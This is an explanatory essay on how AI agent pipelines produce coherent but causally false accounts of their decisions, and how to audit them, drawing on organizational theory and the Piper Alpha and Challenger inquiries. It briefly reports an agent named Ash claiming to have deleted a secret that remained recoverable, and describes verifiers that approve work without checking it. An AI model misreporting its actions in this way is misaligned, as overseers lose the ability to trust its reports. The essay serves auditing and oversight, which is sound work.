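# False accounts of decisions in multi-agent AI pipelines: how they arise and how to audit them

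## What a pipeline's account is and how it can be false

Companies now build software in which several AI agents divide a job. One agent reads a customer's complaint, another looks up the order, and a short script or a further agent turns their work into a decision. When somebody later asks why the system made that decision, another agent often writes the answer. That answer can read well and mention only things that happened, but still give a cause that had nothing to do with the outcome. People who rely on it will then repair the wrong thing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the car's written reasoning is "no obstacles ahead", engineers will look for the wrong fault.

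### The parts of a pipeline

An *agent* is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine or an order database. It runs in a loop, in which it requests a tool, takes in the result and picks its next step. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from *workflows*, in which code fixes the order of the steps in advance. Many people use "agent" more loosely for both, which is convenient because working systems often mix them. A *pipeline* is a set of agents that pass work to one another and end in one output or action.

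Commonly, an *orchestrator* agent plans the work, assigns parts of it to *subagents* and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of automated code review, in which separate subagents check security, test coverage, style and architecture, and the orchestrator merges their findings into a single review. Each subagent works in its own context window, the text a model can take in at once. It then "returns only the summary", according to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The orchestrator never sees most of what the subagent read or tried, and after several such exchanges critical details are often, in Anthropic's words, "lost or summarized away".

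A *handoff* passes control of the conversation to another agent. In OpenAI's developer documentation page *Handoffs*, a triage agent can transfer a customer to a refund agent, which by default sees the whole conversation so far. Developers can add a filter, including a ready-made one that removes every tool call from the history. The next agent then sees what earlier agents wrote but not what they looked up. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* treats ownership of the final answer as the first design choice. After a handoff the specialist replies to the user, whereas a manager agent that calls specialists as tools writes the reply itself, and so reports on work that other agents did.

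The *trace* is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a recorded run of 1 minute 37 seconds in which a root agent (the one at the top) started two subagents that worked in parallel. The subagents produced five of the trace's eleven model responses and four of its ten tool calls, but the root agent wrote the closing message.

A trace may not match what happened in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the *outcome*, which is the state of things when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by reporting that the flight is booked, but only the database shows whether a reservation exists. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) include a real instance, in which an agent named Ash reset an email account and reported that it had deleted a secret, while the data remained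 recoverable. A trace also doesn't list causes. It shows the order of messages, and a reader has to work out whether one message affected the next.

Two more roles matter for an audit. A *summarizing agent* reports what the other agents did and why at the end of the run. In small pipelines, the orchestrator does this. A *reviewing agent* reads the finished run and judges it or names what caused the outcome. Many pipelines also have a verifier, which checks work before it goes out and can send it back for another attempt. Anthropic warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond whether the output is good will approve the output without properly checking it. A reviewing agent with equally vague instructions can fail the same way.

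An *account* is any text that gives a reason for an outcome, whoever wrote it. A letter to a customer can contain one. A reviewing agent's verdict is also an account, so it needs the same checking as the report it judges. Auditors depend on written accounts partly because older explanation tools, which rank the inputs that most influenced a single prediction, are poorly suited to this work. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *From Features to Actions* that such rankings were stable for single predictions but could not reliably show which constraint an agent had broken in a particular failed run.

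### A pipeline for refund requests

Suppose an online marketplace handles refund requests with a pipeline. Three checking agents receive the same request and work on it separately. Each judges whether the parcel was late and whether the seller was at fault. The marketplace's rule is to refund the customer only if both are true, and each agent applies that rule itself before recommending a refund or a refusal.

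A counting step, a few lines of ordinary code, then takes the majority of the three recommendations. It uses only the recommendations, not the six judgments behind them. A summarizing agent writes to the customer with the decision and the reason for it. If the customer complains, a reviewing agent audits the run.

This design is ordinary. In its guide to agents, Anthropic singles out customer support as one of two promising uses, with refunds among the actions that software can carry out. It also recommends running a task several times and combining the results in code when a single attempt does not give enough confidence. The engineers decide what the summarizing agent receives. They might pass it the whole trace, the three recommendations or only the result of the count, and it can write a reason in all three cases.

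### Coherent, supported, causally true

The letter to the customer can have any of three properties, and each calls for different evidence.

A pipeline's account can be *coherent*, meaning that its parts fit together and its conclusion follows from what comes before. Chacón Sartori (2026) points out in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that a reader can assess coherence from the text alone. An account can also be *supported*, meaning that the trace bears out its claims in scope, conditions and time. For example, to support the claim that all three agents found the parcel late, the trace must contain three such findings, about this parcel, from before the count. Finally, an account can correctly state what caused the outcome.

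An account can have the first two properties and lack the third. Suppose a purchasing pipeline must order chairs from one of two suppliers. Supplier A's offer warns that delivery will take two extra weeks, and one of the agents notes the warning in a message. The order goes to supplier B, and the summarizing agent reports that the pipeline chose B because A had warned of a delay. The report is coherent, and the trace contains the warning, the message about it and the order, but the trace doesn't support the claim that the warning caused the choice. A script had already removed A from the list because A's price was above the spending limit, so the order would have gone to B even without the warning.

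Such a report is a *causally false account*. Every event in it took place, but the stated cause did not produce the outcome. A manager who believes it will press A for faster delivery, and A will lose the next order too. A careful auditor will find the mistake by reading the trace if it includes the script's step, but if the pipeline stores only the agents' messages, nothing in the trace contradicts the report.

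Ordinary quality checks can miss a false account. Anthropic's example evaluation of a support agent handling a refund checks that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up, and that the refund went through. These checks are useful, but an agent could pass all of them with a letter whose stated reason played no part in the decision.

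An account can also mislead by naming one real cause and leaving out another. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* therefore sets a higher standard, *faithfulness*, under which an explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. If a customer's refund was refused on two grounds and the letter mentions only one, the letter's account is true but unfaithful.

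Chacón Sartori measured the gap between good explanations and correct ones. A language model worked on two kinds of technical problem, and in each round it stated a hypothesis about the cause and chose an action. The first was to make programs run faster by changing compiler settings. The model saw only coarse hardware counters, which gave little information about what was happening inside the processor. Its actions improved the result 72% of the time, but its hypotheses matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. On one test program, the model proposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache-miss rate stayed at about 22.2% throughout, so the speed-up must have come from something else.

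In the second problem, the model tuned the training of a neural network and had direct access to the error and other relevant quantities. The model's hypotheses were right 90% of the time, but its actions helped only 60% of the time. In one round it correctly traced unstable training to a change of optimization method, but chose a remedy that left the error 52% higher.

Chacón Sartori did not score coherence, because the required output format imposed it in every round. A hypothesis could get credit when a measurement changed by coincidence, and the paper puts the uncertainty in the individual rates at 10 to 15 percentage points. The two problems also differ in ways other than how much the model could see, so the 41% figure does not estimate how often refund letters are right. The experiment does show that a model can keep producing orderly explanations while most of them are wrong, and the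 pattern fits the idea that explanations improve when the cause is visible.

Chacón Sartori expresses that idea as an *observability gap*:

Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes before anyone looks at the observations, and I(O; C) is how much the available observations reduce it. The gap is 0 when the observations fully determine the cause and 1 when they give no information about it. For a summarizing agent, the observations are whatever text the pipeline passes to it. If there are two equally likely causes and both lead to exactly the same text, the gap is 1. The agent will write the same account, or the same range of accounts, whichever cause was at work, and a more capable model would be no better able to identify the cause.

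Such gaps arise easily in pipelines because summaries and filters drop information at each exchange. The exchange itself may also cause a failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a catalogue of failures from 1,642 traces that has misalignment between agents as one of its three broad groups. It adds that interactions can produce failures that no single component shows. An agent that receives each component's own report may therefore find nothing wrong in any of them.

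### Why the explanation comes anyway

A language model that lacks this information often won't say so, as a person might, because it can use what it learned in training to produce text that reads like a reason. Its training data contain many passages in which cache misses slow programs down and late parcels lead to refunds. Chacón Sartori uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between explanations that are "lovely" (simple and satisfying) and explanations that are likely to be true, and argues that training on text people find compelling favors the lovely ones.

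Polishing an explanation may make it less faithful. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes an explanation, others check it for faithfulness, and a "coherence agent" suggests improvements to the prose. The designers expected these improvements to reduce faithfulness somewhat. This was a prediction, not a result, but it is plausible given one sample edit, in which the coherence agent proposed deleting the word "slightly".

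A fluent written explanation also gives no sign when it is wrong. *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2026) argues that a method for explaining a group's decision must recover the structure that organized the decision, and must withhold an explanation if there was no such structure. In 60 debates among 24 agents split into two camps, the paper's mathematical method identified which agents belonged to which camp with an average accuracy of 0.85. It also computed an almost perfectly calibrated flag for runs in which the camps had already merged, leaving no structure to recover.

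People also produce explanations of this sort, which psychologists call *confabulation*. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments on how people explain their own choices and concluded that the explanations come from general beliefs about causes, not from observing one's own thinking. In a department-store study, shoppers comparing clothes in a row picked the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost, then gave the fabric or some other quality as their reason. On this theory, people are right when the real cause is also a plausible one, so a correct report doesn't prove that they observed their own thinking. Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, are more like a pipeline. In an experiment that *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*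 recounts, a patient's right hemisphere saw a snowy scene, and his left hand, which it controls, chose a picture of a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had seen only a chicken claw. When the experimenter asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning the chicken coop. *Reason and less* warns that everyday misreporting and split-brain confabulation may differ more than they resemble each other. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the shopping study concerns the causes of a decision process, which are not the proper target of introspection. That objection matters less for a pipeline, because the cause is what an auditor wants to know.

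Confabulation differs from lying in that confabulating patients, as Chacón Sartori notes, believe what they say. We can apply the same distinction to a language model without settling whether it believes anything. If the summarizing agent in the purchasing example never received the script's step, it had no true account to withhold, so neither telling it to be honest nor asking how sure it was would have helped. If the step was in its input, the false report might instead reflect carelessness, deception or some other problem. An auditor therefore has to find out what text the agent had in its input when it wrote the report.

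## How organizations act without anyone deciding

Some fifty years ago, researchers who study companies, universities and government agencies began to question the assumption that someone decides what an organization does. They have since described several ways an organization can act without any of its members choosing the action. They have also tried to explain why such organizations still produce minutes, reports and press releases that attribute the action to somebody's decision. Anyone who asks why an AI pipeline refused a refund similarly assumes that something in the pipeline decided to refuse it.

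### The garbage can model

The best-known of these theories came out of studies of universities. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described "organized anarchies", whose members have vague or inconsistent goals, don't understand how the organization's processes produce results, and join and leave any given decision as their time allows. Cohen, March and Olsen thought this described part of what almost any organization does, but never all of it.

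In the garbage can model, an organization's decisions come out of four more or less independent streams. The textbook model instead has a sequence in which a problem comes up and people look for options, compare the consequences and choose. *Problems* are whatever people want dealt with, from pay to family trouble. *Solutions* are products that don't yet have a settled use, such as a computer that somebody wants to install before anyone knows what for. *Participants* come and go, depending on what else needs their attention. *Choice opportunities* are occasions that call for a decision, such as signing a contract or filling a job. Each opportunity works like a garbage can into which people throw the problems and solutions they have at hand, and the result depends on what is in the can when the choice is made.

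The three researchers turned the idea into a computer simulation. Each run lasted 20 periods and had 10 participants, 10 choices and 20 problems, with one choice and two problems arriving in each of the first ten periods. In every period each participant worked on a single choice, picking the one nearest to completion among those open to them, and each problem attached itself to a choice in much the same way. A choice went through once

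0.6 × (energy spent on the choice so far) ≥ (energy required by all the problems now attached to it)

The factor 0.6 represents the supply of solutions, which determines how much of the participants' effort does any good.

Suppose three participants, each with 0.55 units of energy per period, work on a choice with two attached problems that require 1.1 units each. Together they add 0.99 effective units per period. After two periods they have 1.98, short of the required 2.2. After three they have 2.97, so the choice goes through and solves both problems. In the model, this is *resolution*. If both problems instead move after the second period to another choice that looks closer to completion, the first choice's requirement drops to zero and it goes through at once, with both problems unsolved. This is *flight*. In *oversight*, a choice comes up while all the problems are attached elsewhere,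 and participants make it quickly without considering any problem.

The simulation varied how much energy the problems required, which problems could reach which choices, which participants could work on which choices, and whether important participants had more or less energy than the rest. Three settings for each gave 81 kinds of organization, and four combinations of arrival orders brought the total to 324 runs. On average, nine of the ten choices went through, but 12.3 of the 20 problems remained unsolved at the end. Only 40% of completed choices solved any problem, and the share depended heavily on how freely problems could move:

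| Energy each problem required | Any problem can reach any choice | Important problems can reach more choices | Each problem can reach only one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (light load) | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| 2.2 (moderate load) | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| 3.3 (heavy load) | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Important choices solved problems less often than unimportant ones. In the runs with a hierarchy, flight or oversight accounted for 86% of the important choices that arrived early, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues connect this with how important choices in complex organizations often seem to just happen.

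A choice made by flight goes through because the problem has gone, but its record would be misleading. The minutes would show a committee discussing the problem for several meetings and then making a choice, and a later reader would naturally conclude that the committee chose as it did to solve the problem. That account would be causally false, like the report that gave supplier A's delivery warning as the cause.

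### The dispute over the simulation

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the simulation and found that its agents move in lockstep, whereas the theory describes loose, accidental movement. They judged the theory and the simulation incompatible and called for a fundamental overhaul of the research built on them.

Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, trace the lockstep mainly to the rule that sends everyone to the choice nearest completion. Participants and problems move together because they apply this rule to the same numbers. When the two problems in the example above leave, the three participants leave with them. The program still counts the choice as made, because the 1.98 units already spent exceed a requirement of zero. This decision with nobody present results from how the program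 counts units and is not evidence about universities. The program also represents solutions only through the factor 0.6, not as separate items.

Johan Olsen replied that the design was deliberate, because it conveys how members of an organization meet the same problems again and again without solving them. He conceded a good deal by saying so, because the 1972 paper had presented this pattern as a result of the simulation, and a pattern that the modelers built in can't also count as a finding. Fioretti and Lomi accepted the criticism and rebuilt the model with participants, problems, solutions and opportunities that wander independently over a grid. Five of the eight original properties survived, including that most decisions solve no problem, that participants keep meeting the same problems, and that important choices are the least likely to solve any. The finding that important problems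 get solved first was among the three that did not.

Even the surviving results need careful interpretation. Oversight outnumbers resolution under every setting of the rebuilt model because, as Fioretti and Lomi explain, oversight needs only a participant, an opportunity and a solution to land on the same square, while resolution also needs a problem there. That follows from everything moving at random, whereas people in real organizations put problems on agendas so that they will meet the right choice. *Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) cites a similar objection by Pinfield, who found that hierarchy and specialization influence who takes part. It also warns that researchers can label a process a garbage can because they fail to understand it. An auditor could likewise conclude that nobody decided because the auditor failed to understand how the decision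 was made.

Other researchers have tested or repaired the model's assumptions about behavior. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) replaced the simulated participants with people. Groups of four faced eight choices and 16 problems over ten periods, and each group played ten times. The most common strategy matched the simulation's rule, but people varied, and the variety helped them coordinate under uncertainty while making it harder to learn as a group. Two of the original critics, Bendor and Shotts (2012), built three models in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*. Behavior in these models can look chaotic in the short run, but the overall pattern of choices depends predictably on how much the agents' preferences conflict, what they pay attention to and how often they make mistakes. In *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*,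 Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020) treat problems, people and solutions as queues that are matched by chance. Later work has therefore kept the idea that organizations can make choices without solving problems, but the 1972 percentages don't show how often this happens.

### "Decision" as a label

In the garbage can model, each choice is still made at a particular moment. Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, questioned whether such a moment exists, arguing that "decision" is a construct, a label that observers put on what an organization did. Mintzberg developed the argument with Langley and others five years later. They defined a decision as a commitment to action and pointed out that in most research, researchers start from an action, such as the purchase of a computer, and assume that a commitment came first. They then look for the commitment and generally find one.

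Langley and colleagues quote an executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." Usually someone summarized a developing position, and the others nodded or stated their terms. They also retell a story about another car company, whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Conceivably nobody had. Someone may have made a clay model of a speculative design, someone else may have seen what it implied for the engineering, and thousands of smaller choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising may then have produced a new car. The story is hearsay, and Langley and her co-authors allow that somebody may have made the decision, but if nobody did, the consultants' question had no correct answer.

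Even when someone did commit the organization, the record may misdate the commitment. Board minutes may record a decision to build a factory that the owner had already made six months earlier, when she visited the site. Interviews introduce another bias. Schwenk, another researcher whom Langley and colleagues cite, suggested that people remember events as more logical and sequential than they were, and that interviewers encourage this by asking about the stages of a decision. An auditor who asks a reviewing agent at which step the pipeline decided likewise prompts it to name a step, whether or not the decision happened at one.

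*Organization Studies* published two replies alongside the 1990 article. Andrew Pettigrew, who had followed the chemical company ICI over many years, preferred to study change in its setting as it unfolds over long periods. Richard Butler defended decisions as a subject of research. He had some evidence for his view from a study he had helped conduct of 150 decision processes in 30 British organizations, which Langley and colleagues single out for its ambition. In *The Concept of Decision*, Chia (1994) objected that people who propose replacing "decision" with "action" or "change" overlook the question of what kind of thing decision-making is.

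The three sides disagree about whether an organization always passes through a point at which it commits itself. Langley and colleagues later took a more moderate position than the title of the 1990 article suggests. They call decision "sometimes an artificial construct" and describe people converging gradually on an image of what they will do, so that commitment grows without a single moment of choice. Butler's cases are compatible with that view. Since only some outcomes have an identifiable decision behind them, an investigator has to find out whether there was one before asking who made it.

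### Decisions that accrete

The sociologist Carol Weiss described how commitment can grow in this way in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), which drew on interviews with 155 officials in American mental health agencies. She wanted to know how research had influenced their decisions, but many of them, including some in senior posts, did not think they made decisions. One official wrote a memo, another answered an inquiry, and another edited a draft regulation. Each step seemed minor, but together the steps ruled out alternatives until only one course remained. The decision had, in Weiss's term, *accreted* without anyone being aware of deciding.

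Weiss's description differs from the claim that a decision is only a label, because in hers the steps do narrow what can happen next. The outcome therefore has causes, but they are spread over many people, and none of them looks like a choice of the outcome. The weakness in her evidence is that officials have reasons to play down their own part, especially in an unpopular policy, and an interview can't easily separate modesty or caution from an accurate report. Still, however officials see themselves, the mechanism requires only that early steps limit later ones and that the people taking them don't see where those steps lead.

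Suppose the refund pipeline's developers add an intake agent, which shortens a customer's complaint to "parcel arrived late" and leaves out that the seller posted it four days after the sale. A lookup script then fetches the courier's record but not the seller's, because the shortened complaint doesn't mention the seller. Under a standing instruction, the three checking agents treat a seller as not at fault unless the file contains evidence of fault. All three recommend refusal, and the letter to the customer says that the marketplace examined the case and found the seller not at fault. But no agent examined the seller's conduct. The developer who wrote the standing instruction never saw this case, and the intake agent made no recommendation.

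### Why organizations tell a story of deciding

Organizations in this position rarely admit that nobody decided, and one explanation is that outsiders expect organizations to decide. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that much formal structure is ceremony. Organizations set up departments, procedures and job titles that their society regards as rational, because these bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. When the official procedure gets in the way of the work, the organization *decouples* the two by keeping the procedure on display, letting the work proceed differently and avoiding close inspection. A report that a committee weighed the options may then describe the procedure outsiders expect, regardless of what the committee did.

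Martha Feldman and James March, one of the inventors of the garbage can model, extended the point to evidence in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). They noticed that organizations collect more information than they use, ask for still more, and gather much of what they cite in support of a decision after they have made it. One reason is that the people who request information often don't bear the cost of collecting it. Feldman and March also argued that information works as a signal. In a culture that admires informed choice, a manager who commissions studies looks competent, even if the studies arrive too late to matter. A thick file is therefore weak evidence that its contents influenced the decision. The dates on the documents are more useful, because they can show which ones came after it.

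Nils Brunsson's 1989 book *The Organization of Hypocrisy* describes organizations that can't meet all the demands placed on them. Such an organization can satisfy some groups by what it says, others by what it formally decides, and others by what it does. A company under pressure over pollution might announce a goal, adopt a plan and keep running the old plant. Talk and decisions can even replace action, because adopting a plan eases the pressure to carry it out. Weiss describes actions with no decision behind them, whereas Brunsson describes decisions that aren't followed by matching action. In Brunsson's cases, an investigator will find a genuine, dated, signed decision that doesn't explain what the organization did.

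People who expect rules to work as written find these ideas hard to accept. In *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science*, on his website, Healy (2010) quotes a passage that calls such people realists. They assume that powerful actors create rules because they want them carried out, so if practice departs from the rules, "someone is cheating, or someone is asleep." The passage treats lasting decoupling of practice from rules as routine and presents the attack on the garbage can model as an example of the realists' discomfort. This reading is partisan, because Bendor and his co-authors had found real faults in the model's research program. But the realists' assumption is a hazard for auditors and official inquiries, since it leads them to look for a culprit behind every mismatch between procedure and practice.

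Treating every decision story as a front would be just as careless. *From Decision to Action in Organizations* (1995) treats decision-making as a social representation, roughly a shared idea through which people make sense of what their organization does. Shared ideas can change behavior. In *Rational Decision-Making as Performative Praxis*, Cabantous and Gond (2011) ask why rational decision-making persists in organizations after decades of scholarly criticism of rational choice theory. They answer that people make the theory come true through what they do. If a purchasing department must score every bid on a form and buy from the highest scorer, the form may once have been for show, but the scores now determine who gets the contract. Only the history of a particular purchase can show whether the scores determined its outcome.

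### What carries over to a pipeline

None of these researchers was writing about language models, and some parts of their theories apply to pipelines better than others. The conditions that let an organization act without anyone deciding are mostly structural, and a pipeline can reproduce them closely.

Fixed routes are the clearest case. Langley and colleagues describe standard operating procedures as a way to act while deciding as little as possible, and the code that passes work between agents does the same job. That code also makes a pipeline less anarchic than the simulated university. In the simulation, when each problem could reach only one choice, at least half of the choices solved problems at every load. Flight is still possible, for example when a verifier questions a refund letter, the orchestrator moves the question to a separate ticket, and the letter goes out. The final report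 may mention the question truthfully and still mislead a reader who assumes it shaped the letter.

Agents in a pipeline also have partial information, often less than Weiss's officials, who could telephone a colleague. The intake agent above had no way to find out that its summary would determine which records the script fetched. Default rules then determine what happens when information is missing. The instruction about sellers made all three checking agents treat missing evidence as a finding.

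That sameness brings back a feature of the garbage can program that the critics rightly rejected for human organizations. People in the laboratory varied in how they played. Three copies of one language model given the same instructions and the same file may vary much less, although their outputs can differ from run to run. If the copies behave alike, three matching recommendations may reflect one shared default, and the second and third add little evidence.

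The motives behind decision stories apply less well to AI agents. A manager may describe an accident as a plan because a promotion depends on it, or keep quiet about a step for fear of blame. A summarizing agent has no career to protect, so a false reason in its report is not evidence of such a motive. Memory also differs. The factory owner could remember her visit to the site and correct the minutes, but a summarizing agent has no such memory unless its developers have given it access to stored notes.

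The company that runs the pipeline has a reputation to protect and regulators to satisfy, so Meyer and Rowan's argument applies to it unchanged. Its staff write the summarizing agent's instructions. If these require every letter to give one clear reason, the agent will tend to supply one even when the refusal came from a shortened complaint, a missing record and a default. An auditor should therefore read the instructions alongside the letter.

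## How inquiries turn scattered events into one story

After a disaster such as an oil platform fire or the breakup of a spacecraft, a government often appoints an inquiry to find out why it happened. The inquiry hears conflicting testimony, collects a large volume of documents, and publishes a single account. Its members usually have more evidence and more time than an agent summarizing a run, but they still have to select events, put them in order and connect them. Researchers have studied how inquiries do this, and an agent's report can be constructed in the same way.

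### Making sense afterwards

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick called the process of building a plausible story of events, mostly afterwards, *sensemaking*. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) discusses Kierkegaard's remark that people live life forward but understand it backward. In Weick's theory, people act, their actions produce some kind of order, and they later treat that order as the justification for what they did. The story has to satisfy the people who acted and anyone they feel accountable to.

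Weick's best-known claim is that sensemaking aims at plausibility more than accuracy. In a passage from his 1995 book that the blog post *Plausibility over Accuracy* (2013) reproduces, he wrote that executives seldom produce accuracy and that, for sensemaking, this is "no big problem". He has a point in an emergency. Firefighters who wait for an accurate picture of a fire may die, while those who act on a rough one soon see where it was wrong. Members of an inquiry don't get this quick correction because they write after the event is over, and other people may act on their story for years before anything shows it to be wrong.

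The questions investigators ask also affect the story. Weick retells Scott Snook's analysis of an incident over Iraq in April 1994, in which two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters and killed 26 people. Snook switched from asking why the pilots had decided to fire to asking how they had come to see the helicopters as hostile. This shifted the story from two bad decisions to what had made the helicopters look hostile. He concluded, to his own discomfort, that he could have made the same mistake in their place.

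People can find a consistent line of thought in answers that had none behind them, as the sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed in an experiment around 1960. He told ten undergraduates that they were trying out a new kind of counseling. Each student asked a counselor in another room a series of questions about a personal problem, and the counselor answered only "yes" or "no". Garfinkel had fixed the answers in advance from a table of random numbers, but the students heard advice in them. Erhard Schüttpelz, a German media theorist, lists the ways they made the answers fit together. They expected later answers to complete an incomplete one, reinterpreted earlier questions to fit new answers, and attributed incoherence to learning. Some confronted contradictions openly, but many contradictions went unnoticed. The experiment is an extreme case, because the students had every reason to trust the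 counselor.

### Garfinkel's jurors

In the 1950s, Garfinkel and the lawyer Saul Mendlovitz also studied tape recordings of real jury deliberations in Wichita, Kansas. The jurors gradually put together a version of events that made the contradictory testimony understandable, and they worked out what justified their result only after they had reached it. Garfinkel summed this up as "the outcome comes before the decision". In the usual picture of a trial, jurors establish the facts and apply the law before they reach a verdict.

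Interviewers had also spoken to the jurors afterwards, and the jurors' accounts didn't match the tapes. The sociologist Thomas Eberle recounts that jurors looking back picked out the evidence that agreed with the court's official rules. Under those rules, a good juror considers only the law and the evidence, sets sympathy aside and withholds judgment until the closing arguments. Jurors could recite these rules because the court had taught them, but couldn't describe the everyday rules they had also followed, such as not questioning what everybody knows. When interviewers pointed out discrepancies, jurors became anxious and soon broke off the interview.

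The study is strong because it compares a recording with a later account of the same event, but outsiders could not check the comparison because Garfinkel and Mendlovitz were not allowed to publish the transcripts. They estimated that becoming a juror changes at most 5% of how a person makes decisions, but called this an impression. Eberle finds the result striking but doubts that it holds for all everyday decisions, and accepts it as a hypothesis for further research. Robert Schmidt, another sociologist, extends the result to scientists, who often assign a clear research design to a project only when they write the article.

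In *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, written in 1959, Garfinkel (2019) lists members of boards of inquiry with jurors, physicists and children. In his view, all of them have rules for what counts as a correct finding, and they treat a statement as a fact when it meets those rules. A reader of an official report therefore needs to know which rules its writers used.

### The Cullen Report on Piper Alpha

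On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers, according to BTW Media. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held the public inquiry and published his report in 1990. He concluded that condensate, a flammable liquid, had escaped from a pump. Workers had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance and closed the opening with a temporary plate. The night shift had not learned from the work permits or the shift handover that the valve was missing, and they tried to restart the pump.

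The disaster killed the operators, so Cullen had to infer what they knew from survivors, paperwork and technical evidence. He stated his conclusion on the balance of probabilities, the civil courts' standard, meaning he thought it more likely than not.

In *Authoritative sensemaking in a public inquiry report* (2004), the organizational researcher Andrew Brown analyzed how the Cullen Report persuades its readers. He uses the term *verisimilitude* for the appearance of truth, which such reports gain by following strict conventions. The Cullen Report has the numbered paragraphs, technical drawings and impersonal narrator that readers expect from a reliable official document. In this format, an inference about what a dead man knew looks much the same as the measured size of a pipe.

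Brown also calls such reports *monological*, meaning that one voice tells the story. Survivors, managers and lawyers for several companies speak for themselves at a public hearing and contradict one another. In the report, the narrator introduces each witness and decides how much weight the evidence deserves, so readers see the disagreements only after the narrator has settled them.

Brown also argues that inquiry reports use these devices to take the politics out of a disaster, support institutions, and calm the public with myths about our power to control events. This is harder to accept for Piper Alpha. Cullen judged the government's safety inspections of the platform so superficial that they were of little use, and the government later moved offshore safety to a different regulator. Both are odd results for a report meant to support institutions. Brown's analysis explains why readers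 believe such a report before checking it, but they can't use it to judge whether Cullen was right, because a correct report would also use numbered paragraphs and a single narrator.

Retelling can then make a finding sound more certain than it did in the original. The summary site Psych Safety's *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* states as fact that the night shift did not know about the missing valve and started the pump, leaving out Cullen's "more likely than not". The omission need not be deliberate, since a summary has to leave something out and the events can be followed without a phrase about the standard of proof.

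The same summary also emphasizes that while Piper Alpha burned, neighboring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the fire because the men in charge there did not believe they could shut down production without permission from shore. Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, explains the disaster partly by "distorted communication" and discusses reforms that rig owners might rationally adopt. These explanations can all be true because they answer different questions. The missing valve explains why the explosion happened, and the continued pumping helps explain why the fire was so destructive. A writer who refers to "the cause of the disaster" leaves unclear which of these they have explained.

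### Two explanations of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. That June, a Presidential Commission led by William Rogers reported that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster rocket after the joint's rubber O-ring seals failed. Photographs of smoke at the joint, recovered wreckage and laboratory tests supported this physical explanation, which has held up.

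The dispute is about why NASA launched. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. NASA managers challenged the advice in a teleconference, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed it. The Commission concluded that they did so at NASA's urging and against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the senior officials who gave final approval had not known that the engineers still opposed the launch.

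The version that became common knowledge was simpler. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* sums it up as managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overriding the engineers' last-minute objections. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she explains that a cost-benefit calculation becomes amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taint it so that intentional wrongdoing or harm results. The simple version leaves out the officials who had not known and a chapter in the Commission's report on how NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage over several years.

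Vaughan herself began with the simple version. She was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* she recalls that, going by the Commission's report, NASA seemed to have "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She then read the documents behind the report at the National Archives. According to the consultancy Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, her material included 160 interviews conducted for the Commission, 122,000 pages from NASA, and her own interviews. Reading an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager, she realized that the commissioner had misunderstood the manager's language. A "waiver", for example, sounds like permission to ignore a rule, but at NASA it was a formal step that the rules provided for.

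Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) explains the launch as a result of people following the rules. Engineers had found O-ring damage on earlier flights, analyzed it, judged that a safety margin remained and recommended flying again. Each safe return made the next instance of damage look more normal. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from a US health agency, she also identified a second cause, which was that knowledge was scattered among groups that told one another little. On the evening before the launch, the engineers' data looked inconsistent because hot gas had also got past O-rings on a warm day. NASA's managers expected recommendations to rest on solid numbers, and the engineers' recommendation against launching was weak by that standard.

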